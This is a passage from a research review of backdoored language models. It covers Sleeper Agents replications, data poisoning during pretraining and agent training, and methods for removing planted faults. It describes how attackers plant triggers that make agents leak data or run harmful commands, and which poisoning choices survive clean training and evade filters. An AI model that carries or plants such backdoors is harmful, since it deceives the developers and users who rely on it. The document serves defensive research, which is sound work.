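*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a close replication of the hatred experiment on two openly available Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers made five backdoored models, all of which showed the behaviour on 100% of triggered prompts. They then tried to remove it with two kinds of training that did not include the trigger. Both used the same public set of instructions, with answers written by a Qwen model. Qwen answered as a helpful and harmless assistant for ordinary SFT, and in the voice of a pirate for pirate training.

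The backdoored models differed in size, in whether their examples came from distilled reasoning, and in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The replicators counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics did not drop substantially.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Tokens of backdoor training | Backdoor after ordinary SFT | Backdoor after pirate training |
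|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

The ordinary SFT column supports Sleeper Agents, because the backdoor survived in four of the five organisms. The pirate column shows how much survival depends on the type of training. An organism already gives ordinary, helpful answers when the trigger is absent, so ordinary SFT changes it very little. Training it to talk like a pirate changes its answer to every training prompt. The replicators suspect that this change carries over to triggered prompts, so that the model answers them like a pirate instead of professing hatred. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues'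 finding that training disturbs old behaviour more when it changes a model's answers more.

Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove at both model sizes, the reverse of what Sleeper Agents found. The amount of training can't explain this, because the undistilled 8B model had less than a third as much backdoor training as the distilled one, and its backdoor was still harder to remove. The original data may explain the reversal. Hubinger has said that the distilled examples in Sleeper Agents repeated the hateful phrase more times than the plain ones did, while the replicators used the same range of repetitions for both. If the repetitions made the difference, the original comparison is weak evidence that deceptive reasoning makes backdoors harder to remove.

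The replication also found backdoors harder to remove from the 8B models than from the comparable 70B ones. Sleeper Agents found that larger models kept their backdoors more often, but it varied model size only in its reinforcement learning experiments. The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but the size effect may not hold for SFT.

### Learning rates and the cost of removal

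Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B organisms in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps. The one-step equation from Zhan and colleagues implies that a third of the learning rate should need only about three times as many steps, provided the gradients stay the same. The much larger increase suggests that the gradients change, and that large steps have an effect that many small steps don't reproduce.

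Other researchers found a similar pattern in a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had prompted to behave differently on two sets of inputs. Suppose training on one set changed the behaviour on the other within 100 steps. If the number of steps needed were inversely proportional to the learning rate, training at a tenth of the rate would take 1,000 steps. But in some of their settings 6,000 were not enough, and in a few even 50,000 would not have been. So a report that a backdoor survived fine-tuning may only mean that the learning rate was too low.

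Training at high learning rates also reduces a model's abilities, and the replicators call the loss in their cleaned models fairly substantial. Pirate training did the most damage on the instruction-following test, partly because a model that talks like a pirate can't repeat a sentence word for word when asked. The replicators expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not test this on the sleeper agents. In the Qwen experiments, a small amount of training on benchmark problems recovered most of the lost performance, and the unwanted behaviour mostly did not return.

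On the hardest 8B organism, the replicators first trained a small set of added weights, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). They then trained all the model's weights, which worked better but still left the backdoor in place. Raising the learning rate further brought the backdoor down to about 50% under pirate training, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%, which was too large a loss. Ordinary SFT at the same rate had no effect on the backdoor.

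### Backdoors that came back

Pirate training suppresses the backdoor without erasing it. When the replicators trained the cleaned models to talk normally again, the models went back to professing hatred when the trigger appeared. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training had changed only the small set of added weights. No company wants an assistant that talks like a pirate, so the obvious next step would be to train it to talk normally again, which would bring the backdoor back.

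Some backdoors also returned during a single training run. The attack success rate fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same clean training continued. The replicators saw this in several runs of ordinary SFT on the 70B model organisms, and much less often in pirate training. The training loss sometimes spiked when the backdoor returned. High learning rates alone don't explain this, because it happened at lower ones too. The replicators could not predict or prevent it.

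A single measurement at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of removal. A developer who stopped training when the backdoor was least active would report a clean model, and a customer might then restore the backdoor with a few hundred steps of harmless fine-tuning.

### Organisms that lost their backdoors

Several other teams built sleeper agents whose backdoors did not survive further training. Sara Price and colleagues made one from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes their sleeper agent as an open reconstruction of the hatred organism. The replicators removed its backdoor with ordinary SFT, and the model lost little ability. They did the same with an organism from the research group Cadenza Labs and with a third that a colleague had trained using LoRA. Earlier attempts by other researchers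 to build organisms with lasting backdoors had also failed. Those attempts generally used smaller models and less backdoor training than Hubinger's team did.

A study of political flattery gives the clearest result contrary to Sleeper Agents. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 300 examples to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative ones, and added a hidden instruction telling it to do so. The trigger was the user's politics. The researchers then trained the model to give liberal answers to 2,400 clearly liberal users, which it already did. Its conservative answers to conservative users fell from nearly 100% to about 12%, with no loss on a general knowledge test.

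That result depended on the random seed and the learning rate. With a different seed, the same training reduced the behaviour by 58 percentage points instead of 88. At a tenth of the learning rate, it reduced the behaviour by only 5 points.

Adversarial training also worked. The researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to 16 subtly conservative users, most of them recognisable by little more than a liking for guns. The model then gave liberal answers to 85% of openly conservative users, and to 99% when trained on 800 such examples. In Sleeper Agents, the rate of triggered behaviour was still 100% after similar training.

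The type of trigger may explain much of the difference. A fixed marker is either in the prompt or not, and Hubinger's adversarial prompts never contained it. Political leaning comes in degrees, so the subtle examples contained a weak form of the real trigger, and training on them worked directly against the backdoor. The model also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model failing to recognise the trigger, and it might respond as before if it later recognised the trigger again.

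Neither this study nor the one by Price and colleagues contradicts Sleeper Agents outright, since both used small models and Hubinger's team also found backdoors in small models easy to remove. The replication weakens this defence based on model size, because its most persistent backdoor was in a model with only 8 billion parameters.

### What makes an organism hard to clean

The replicators later planted 15 different backdoors in Llama 8B to find out what makes a backdoor survive training that doesn't target it. The triggers included markers and ordinary sentences, and the behaviours ranged from insults to speaking Spanish. For each backdoored model, they measured how much of the behaviour remained at each level of decline in mathematical ability.

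How the researchers installed the behaviour mattered most. Organisms whose behaviour came from a fixed hidden instruction lost it under pirate training without losing mathematical ability, probably because they learned to ignore the instruction. The Gemma model in the political study relied partly on such an instruction, which may have made its behaviour easier to remove. The behaviour lasted longer in organisms trained by updating all their weights than in those trained with LoRA. Even in the more resistant organisms, pirate training reduced the behaviour by about 25% on average before mathematical ability fell by 10%.

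How long a backdoor lasted also depended on the backdoor itself. Some lasted even when the researchers had planted them with LoRA, and others were fragile even when planted by training all the weights. The researchers found no clear rule that separated the two groups. Arbitrary markers lasted about as long as meaningful sentences, and fixed phrases about as long as varied responses. There was weak evidence that hostile behaviours lasted longer than friendly ones.

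Several factors from the earlier work failed to hold up:

- The SOAP optimizer, which had seemed to protect the backdoor in Llama 70B, gave little extra protection here.
- Longer backdoor training made the 70B organisms more robust but did not help beyond a certain point with the 15 backdoors.
- In Qwen models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models mostly kept their backdoors better at one learning rate, but the pattern vanished at a slightly higher one.

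Distilled reasoning was the exception and again made backdoors easier to remove. The replication and its sequel both contradict Sleeper Agents on this point.

To check whether pirate training simply erases whatever a model has learned most recently, the researchers trained Llama 8B on the answers to a general knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, so recent training can survive, at least when it consists of simple facts. The researchers did not run the same check on a complex skill.

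### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Most of these replications used only SFT, but developers now do much of their post-training with reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues tested both on coding agents, which are models that run commands to fix software. They planted a backdoor that made the agents issue a harmful command, and it initially worked on 100% of triggered inputs. They then trained the agents on ordinary coding tasks, first with SFT and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

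| Model | After planting | After clean SFT | After clean GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the change in attack success came from SFT. Each figure is based on 100 triggered inputs, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to a single response. In a second test, where the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, attack success in the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, or by six responses. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether the increase would recur.

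This order of training puts reinforcement learning at a slight disadvantage, because SFT had already removed whatever was easy to remove. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a run without that disadvantage, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen coding agent was trained with GRPO on clean tasks right after the backdoor was planted. Attack success rose from 94.8% to 95.5% after six steps and 96.2% after twelve. Twelve steps is a short run, but in that time the agent regained most or all of the ability on ordinary tasks that it had lost when the backdoor was planted.

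SFT worked better than reinforcement learning in these results, as it did in Sleeper Agents. This fits with reinforcement learning's tendency to stay close to a model's existing answers. It is not a rule, however, because Sanderson and colleagues reduced a planted backdoor to near zero with ordinary PPO on clean data.

### Objections to the planted backdoors

Critics of *Sleeper Agents* argued from the start that the result was unsurprising. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher quoted in thezvi's *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, summarised it as models learning what people train them to learn, with bigger models forgetting less. He pointed out that if the researchers had mixed the backdoor examples into the safety training, everyone would expect the model to behave differently in different years. He read the experiment as showing only that the order of the training examples doesn't matter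 very much.

Hubinger replied that the interesting part is the safety training that did not work. It was also an attempt to teach the models something, and they failed to learn it for cases when the backdoor's trigger was present. Pope's point about order makes the result more worrying for a developer, because post-training can correct a model only if later examples can override earlier ones.

Pope also objected that we can learn little from a model trained to deceive about one that might come to deceive by itself, because the causes are so different. This matters less for poisoning, since an attacker plants the fault on purpose, just as the experimenters did. But the experiment is far from a natural case of deceptive alignment. Hubinger's team did find that editing a model's written reasoning changed its behaviour, which suggests that the reasoning played a real role. But the team had supplied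 that reasoning, and Hubinger told AXRP that a natural case would certainly differ in ways that are hard to predict.

Nora Belrose, another critic, argued that a naturally deceptive model would have to recognise its opportunity to deceive in many contexts, and that safety training might destroy most of those triggers. Hubinger told The Inside View that his results did not rule this out. In the political study, a trigger that took many forms was easier to train against than a fixed marker, which gives her argument some support.

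The amount of backdoor training raises a separate doubt. The replicators' largest datasets contained about 470,000 distinct examples, nearly half of them probably showing the bad behaviour. An accidental fault in training data would normally involve far fewer. Zhan and colleagues used 2,345 pairs of examples, and clean SFT removed most of the effect. The political study used 300 examples, with the same outcome. These experiments differ in too many other ways to compare properly, but the replicators found the same tendency within their 70B models, where copies saved later in backdoor training resisted SFT better than earlier ones. A 100% attack success rate at the start evidently doesn't measure how firmly a model has learned the behaviour. But quantity is only part of the explanation, because the 8B organism that survived everything had the least backdoor training of the five.

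The most damaging objection may be that results depend on incidental training choices, because this applies to successes and failures alike. Whether ordinary SFT removed the planted behavior from the 70B distilled organism depended on the optimizer, and changing the random seed shifted the political result by 30 points. Each organism is in effect one sample from a wide range of possible outcomes. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with methods that inspect a model's internal workings. Their results also depend strongly on how researchers trained the organism.

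### What one surviving backdoor establishes

Defenders of Sleeper Agents can answer much of this criticism by noting that the paper made a limited claim. Jesse Mu, one of the researchers, asked whether a developer could put a backdoored model through an entire safety pipeline and guarantee the result. He answered that "in some cases, we can't," as quoted by thezvi. One surviving backdoor is enough to justify that answer, however many other organisms lose theirs. The replicators do not dispute the original result, and they found another example in the 8B organism that kept its backdoor through both remedies.

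Proof that some backdoors can survive fine-tuning matters most when there is an attacker. The attacker can make several poisoned models, test each against ordinary fine-tuning, and release the one whose backdoor survives. The buyer therefore needs a remedy that works on any model the attacker might release.

*Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it did not measure what share of planted backdoors would survive a typical developer's training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that it also did not estimate how many malicious models are in circulation or how likely deception is to arise on its own. The researchers who replicated the work now believe that lasting backdoors are harder to plant than the original paper led people to think.

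A backdoor that survives three kinds of training may not survive a fourth. The replicators predict that pirate training would also stop the behaviour in the original Claude organisms, but they have not tested this. In their own models, the behaviour returned when normal speech did. All the organisms in these experiments acquired their backdoors after pretraining, through fine-tuning or prompting, whereas an attacker who poisons web text would plant one during pretraining, with far less control over how the model learns it.

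## Backdoors followed through a whole training pipeline

An attacker who poisons web text plants the backdoor during pretraining, so any later training stage could remove it. To test whether it lasts, several teams have pretrained models from scratch on poisoned text, given them clean post-training and measured attack success along the way. Other teams started with a backdoored model and trained it into an agent that runs commands or uses websites. SFT weakened some of these backdoors and made others visible for the first time.

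### Four behaviours planted during pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models, using poisoned documents that made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then trained the models on clean data with SFT and DPO to make them helpful and safe.

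| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after clean SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Survived, most clearly in the larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests (jailbreaking) | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favouring one product over a rival, or a false claim over a true one | No | Survived |

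The researchers counted a behaviour as persistent if the poisoned models still differed measurably from unpoisoned ones after DPO. The gibberish backdoor easily meets that standard. The evidence on products and false claims is weaker because the researchers only compared the probabilities of two prewritten answers. This shows which answer the model favours, but not how often it would make the claim in its own words. Favouring a product or false claim also has no trigger here, so it is a planted bias rather than a backdoor.

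The jailbreaking result is harder to interpret. The poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones, but the trigger still affected them, and their answers often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently, because they had received only about 5% of the full pretraining for models of this type. If so, a more capable model might keep the backdoor.

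Base models follow conversations poorly, so the team measured most of the behaviours only after SFT and after DPO. Their figures therefore don't show whether SFT strengthened or weakened the backdoors.

### An agent trained from poisoned text

Hu and colleagues measured attack success after every stage. They pretrained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison again made up 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. All the later training was clean:

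- SFT used about 144,000 examples of command-line work, general instructions and safe answers.
- DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety.
- GRPO used 200 command-line tasks with checkable results.

The finished agents turn a user's request into a command for the computer to run. The backdoor makes them issue a command that would run an attacker's code instead. The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. A rare trigger doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker must place it where the agent will read it. An ordinary trigger might appear by chance in a user's own request.

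The table shows average attack success over three training runs. A triggered prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 answers contains the harmful command (Pass@32).

| Trigger | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
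| Rare | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Unpoisoned models never issued the command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without a trigger. They also did ordinary work about as well as unpoisoned models. The poisoned 4B agents began with the correct command on 67.2% of clean tasks, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned agent.

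On average, attack success rose sharply during clean SFT, which taught the models the conversation format, and then changed little. One of the three 4B runs with the ordinary trigger, however, had already reached 85% before SFT, while the other two were below 5%. All three 0.6B runs with that trigger were at 3% or more before SFT, but one fell to 0.2% afterward, even though the same training brought the backdoor out in most models.

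DPO had little chance to remove the backdoor. For the 4B model, it took 25 minutes, compared with nearly eight hours for SFT on the same number of processors. Its examples also concerned safety rather than command-line work. These results therefore don't contradict Sanderson and colleagues, whose DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor planted during SFT.

### What a success rate of 92.7% means

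An agent with a 92.7% success rate on this measure may misbehave in far fewer than 92.7% of its answers. If each answer independently had an 8% chance of containing the harmful command, about 93% of prompts would still count as successes, because the chance that at least one of 32 answers contains it is 1 − 0.92³², or about 0.93.

The study's appendix also gives the rate per answer, which is much higher than 8% for the 4B model with the ordinary trigger and much lower with the rare one.

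| Model, after GRPO | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 answers | Ordinary trigger, per answer | Rare trigger, any of 32 answers | Rare trigger, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The harmful answers are concentrated on certain prompts. If every prompt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance per answer of producing the harmful command, about 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once in the 4B model. Only 10.5% did, and on those prompts the command appeared in about 17% of answers.

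Pass@32 is a reasonable way to estimate the risk over many attempts, but a developer who draws one answer per prompt will see the lower rate of 1.8%. At that rate, even a developer who knew the trigger and tested 50 prompts containing it would miss the backdoor about 40% of the time.

### Stated rules and demonstrated behaviour

The figures so far come from poisoned documents that state a rule in ordinary prose. For the rhyming model, such a document would mention in passing that assistants answer dated questions in verse. The researchers also tried documents that demonstrate the behaviour, which for the rhyming model would be transcripts of an assistant answering dated questions in verse.

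Stated rules worked far better than demonstrations. In the 4B model after GRPO, stated rules gave a 92.7% success rate with the ordinary trigger, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. This is a problem for developers who filter their data, because a rule stated in prose is harder to spot than a strange transcript.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a stated rule may teach something more like a fact. SFT teaches the model to act as an agent without contradicting that fact, so the model can still apply it in a format absent from the poisoned data. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

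The conversation format may also explain part of the gap. An outside attacker wouldn't know which format the finished agent would use, so the demonstrations used many public formats but not that one. The models may have linked the behaviour to the wrong formats. But Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations also used formats that differed from the final one, and their gibberish backdoor survived almost perfectly. Demonstrations can evidently be enough for a very simple behaviour.

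### The amount of poison and the size of the model

The share of poisoned data matters less than one might expect for simple backdoors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor that made the model output gibberish worked about as well with 0.01% of the training data poisoned as with 0.1%, and it still survived at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, but 100 were not. For the 13B model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

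Those models received no post-training, so the experiment tested whether a backdoor could be planted, not whether it would survive. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, and the harmful command never appeared after any stage of post-training at any size they tested. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the backdoor barely survived in the 4B agent, which issued the command at least once in 32 answers on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of answers overall. Running an attacker's command is also more complicated than writing gibberish, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference between the two experiments comes from post-training.

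Larger models were more vulnerable in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues. All three sizes were trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean text, and the average success rate of the backdoor rose with size for both triggers. With the ordinary trigger, the 4B runs ended between 87.9% and 96.7%, above every run of the smaller models. The ranges for the two smaller sizes overlapped, with the 0.6B runs ending between 0.5% and 30.6% and the 1.7B runs between 24.4% and 83.5%.

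The researchers suspect that larger models retain a rare association better through post-training. Larger models may also have learned it better before post-training. The measurements can't distinguish these explanations, because the base models mostly couldn't express the behaviour and the differences between sizes were already large after SFT.

Extra runs did not show the same trend. Each model received 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare trigger, in a corpus suited to its size. The backdoor's final success rate was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. These were single runs, so chance could explain the pattern, but they make the effect of size less certain when there is less poison. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only for the attack that makes a model repeat its prompt.

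### Agents built on a backdoored model

Developers often download a model and train it for their own purpose, and the supplier may already have planted a backdoor in it. Zhan and colleagues tested coding agents in this situation. Clean SFT removed most of the backdoor, and model size had no consistent effect. Reinforcement learning left the rest about the same.

The main SFT stage had already gone through its 5,000 examples nearly five times, and another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered the 7B model's attack success rate only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then trained on 4,871 examples that the model had not seen, and the rate fell to 2% after a further 3,100 updates. A comparison run that kept using the old examples stayed at 16%. The result is promising for developers, but it doesn't prove that the drop came from the examples being new. The comparison run lasted only 800 updates,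 and the new examples were failed attempts at tasks, while the old ones were successful.

Small changes in the experiment greatly affected the results. The same procedure left attack success at 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model when the researchers used an earlier division of the data, which had slightly more poisoned examples and included some tasks in more than one part. A malicious supplier can also deliberately make a backdoor more likely to survive. Zhan and colleagues did this in the 7B model, raising final attack success from 20% to 76%.

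Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that fine-tuning on clean data barely weakened backdoors. They planted backdoors that made agents leak users' data, one in a customer-service agent and one in a web-browsing agent. After clean fine-tuning, attack success stayed above 90% in the customer-service agent and at 100% in the web agent.

The customer-service agent's clean data came mostly from unrelated tool-use tasks, so training on it may not have affected the backdoor. That explanation doesn't work for the web agent, whose clean data came from the same dataset used to plant the backdoor, minus the poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples is another possible reason. The web agent was trained on roughly 11,000, compared with 2,345 for the coding agents. The experiments differed in too many other ways to settle the question.

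Boisvert and colleagues also planted backdoors without direct access to the training set. Developers often have a strong model use websites or tools, then train a smaller model on records of what it did. The researchers placed hostile instructions where the strong model would read them, and it followed some of them. The smaller models followed the same instructions on 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks before training on the records, and on 100% and 92% afterwards.

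### Reinforcement learning on clean tasks

Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored customer-service agent with three passes of GRPO on 200 tasks that did not contain the trigger. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward might not have discouraged the leak even if some tasks had contained the trigger, because the agent could send off a user's data and still finish the task. A backdoor that sent the web agent to another site would be easier to penalize, since that agent completed only 5% of its tasks when triggered.

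The coding agents provide a weaker test. Their reinforcement learning ran for 150 updates, compared with 3,000 for SFT, and used a hundredth of the learning rate. The 7B agent improved from solving 6.7% of test tasks to 9.0%, but the 30B agent slipped from 5.3% to 4.7%. If training doesn't improve the behaviour it rewards, it can hardly be expected to remove a behaviour that never appears during training. The GRPO stage used by Hu and colleagues is more informative because it greatly improved the agents' performance on ordinary tasks but left most of the backdoor in place. *Kerkoporta* found the same combination in a shorter run.

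Reinforcement learning sometimes increased attack success. In the earlier version of the coding experiment, success in the 7B model rose from 51% to 70% when the trigger came at the earliest possible point. A change of 19 responses in 100 is hard to explain by chance, but Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused it.

A hidden behaviour's rise during reinforcement learning is easier to explain when the behaviour itself earns reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), the rate of such a behaviour was at most 0.2% after SFT. Reinforcement learning raised it to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and to 13–30% on other inputs. A more weakly planted version did not increase.

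### Why SFT erodes one backdoor and reveals another

Part of the difference comes from when the attacker planted the backdoor. The coding agents could already issue commands when they acquired the backdoor, and attack success started at 100%, so it could not rise. The models poisoned during pretraining had learned an association but could rarely act on it. SFT taught them to act, which could raise attack success even if it also weakened the association.

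SFT can weaken the association between a trigger and harmful commands and still make the backdoor more dangerous, because the model produces usable commands more often. Suppose a base model produces a usable command in 5% of its answers, and the association makes 80% of those commands harmful. Its attack success is 4%. If SFT raises the share of usable commands to 95% but weakens the association so that only 55% of them are harmful, attack success rises to about 52%. These numbers are invented, but the rise is similar to that in the 4B model with the ordinary trigger, where attack success per answer went from 3.8% to 48.7%.

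Whether a backdoor carries over to the finished agent also depends on how general the association is. A rule that applies in any format can carry over, while a habit tied to particular transcripts may not. The comparison between stated rules and demonstrations supports this, because both used the same models, clean data and later training. The coding backdoor may have been narrower because it came from examples of one specific response in one kind of task. A direct test would plant the same behaviour both ways at both stages, which nobody has done.

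Clean data that resembles the poison may help to remove a backdoor, but it is unclear how much, and a developer can't rely on it. The gradient account suggests that clean examples similar to triggered inputs should use many of the same weights and so weaken the backdoor. The coding agents fit this idea, since their clean SFT used the same kind of task as the backdoor. So does the failed jailbreaking backdoor, because Zhang and colleagues took harmful requests for the poison from the same public dataset that supplied safe answers for SFT. But they also took the instructions for their prompt-repeating poison from a dataset they used in SFT, and that backdoor survived. The web agent also kept its backdoor despite very similar clean data.

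### Small models and short training runs

In these experiments, the largest model that went through both poisoned pretraining and clean post-training had 7 billion parameters, and the largest that also went through reinforcement learning had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable because attack success was still rising at the largest size they tested, but this extrapolates far beyond their data, which covers only three sizes of one type of model.

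It also depends on whether success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus was about 59 times as large as the one in their experiment, so an attacker would need around 30 million documents to poison 0.1% of it. If only the number matters, the original 500,000 might be enough. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered for backdoors that produce gibberish, but there is no comparable evidence for a backdoor that has to survive agent training.

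Commercial post-training is also much longer and more varied. The reinforcement learning in Hu and colleagues' pipeline used 200 tasks, each requiring a single command, compared with 29,800 prompts for Instella-MoE. A longer run could weaken the backdoor, or strengthen it if the behaviour helped earn reward. The pipeline also left out midtraining, which could dilute the poison with better data. The planted behaviour was one fixed command, so the results may not apply to a backdoor that has to adapt, such as one that hides a different flaw in each program it edits.

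Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers of large models could measure some of this themselves by planting harmless backdoors in pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and checking which ones remain after all training is finished.

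## Erasing a behaviour versus suppressing it

In most experiments so far, the later training did not target the backdoor, so any effect on it was accidental. A developer who knows about a fault can train against it directly, and some methods then stop the behaviour almost completely. It is harder to tell whether the behaviour is gone or would come back with more training or different prompts.

### Five algorithms against the same fault

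An ongoing project from 2026 compared five training algorithms for removing a known fault. The researchers took models from three families, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, and trained them to answer multiple-choice questions by following a cue in the prompt. The cue was a piece of grading code, a metadata tag or the opinion of an invented authority. Afterwards, the models followed the cue at least 98.5% of the time. The researchers then trained them on questions with the same cues, but favoured the correct answers.

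| Algorithm | Average drop in cue-following | Range | Why it failed, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83 points | 63 to 95 | It did not fail |
| SDFT (a self-distillation method) | 16 points | 0 to 70 | Weak signal from the teacher |
| GRPO and PPO | 13 points | 0 to 98 | Every sampled answer earned the same reward |
| DPO | 9 points | 0 to 69 | The loss fell but the behaviour stayed |

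SFT shows the model the right answer, so it works even if the model would never have produced that answer. In every failed GRPO or PPO run, the models followed the cue in every sample, so the rewards never differed. Results also depended on the random seed. In one Llama model, the same GRPO training cut cue-following by 82 and 77 points with two seeds and not at all with a third.

The researchers attribute DPO's failure to its fading training signal. That is probably not the whole explanation, because a small β should largely prevent the fading, and DPO failed even at β = 0.01. It had no effect in 35 of 36 combinations of settings and models, and almost none in the other. DPO may also fail because it trains the model on fixed pairs of answers and never on what the model itself writes.

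The experiment's setup favoured SFT, because the questions used for removal came from the same source as those used for planting and carried the same cues. On held-out questions, models cleaned with SFT still followed the cue 47% of the time on average. The 20-billion-parameter model is an odd test of removing a planted fault, because it followed the grading-code cue 91.5% of the time before any planting.

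The researchers nevertheless describe the SFT result as erasure. In a control experiment, the cleaned models followed the cues 26% to 34% of the time, compared with 33% to 44% for models that had never had the fault. But the rate of cue-following doesn't measure how easily the fault would return.

The tests of further training are more informative. More SFT on ordinary questions lowered cue-following in the cleaned models from 47% to 33%, while DPO raised it slightly, to 52%. SFT also cut cue-following from 89% to 36% in models that DPO had failed to clean. None of this further training encouraged the models to follow cues, so it was a fairly gentle test.

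### Training the behaviour back in

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher test. The researchers also trained models to follow cues to wrong answers, then used 1,000 cued questions with correct answers to try to remove the behaviour. They then trained the models further on either 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or up to 2,000 new examples of cue-following.

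They also introduced a removal method called PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning). In ordinary GRPO, the model writes each answer from the beginning, so once it rarely starts to cheat, it gets little practice at recovering from a bad start. PEARL saves bad answers from the faulty model, cuts them off at random points and makes the model in training continue from there. It rewards continuations that reach the right answer, and compares each continuation only with others that had the same beginning. PEARL builds on a finding by Qi and colleagues that standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

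The table shows how often a cue made GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, switch from a correct answer to the planted wrong one. The rate was 26.1% before the researchers planted the fault and 70.3% afterwards.

| Removal method | After removal | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 2,000 cue-following examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

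Unrelated training roughly doubled the rate for every method, but the rate stayed well below the original model's 26.1%. Even training on 2,000 new cue-following examples had a limited effect. It brought the SFT and GRPO models to about half the 70.3% that the original model reached when the researchers planted the fault with the same number of examples. If the two rounds of training were otherwise similar, the cleaned models had not retained the behaviour in a form that was easy to revive.

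PEARL was not always the most durable method. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, SFT held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cue-following examples. He and colleagues suggest that SFT did well because its examples directly targeted a narrow cue. GRPO without an initial round of SFT failed on this model, leaving the rate at 74.8%. Ordinary SFT on the unrelated reasoning examples then reduced it to 5.2%, again removing a fault that reinforcement learning had left in place.

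The researchers tested a second fault, emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This fault has no single trigger to train against, so the researchers trained the model on 500 general safety examples. The share of misaligned answers fell from 29.5% to 3.8% with SFT, 3.2% with GRPO and 1.0% with PEARL.

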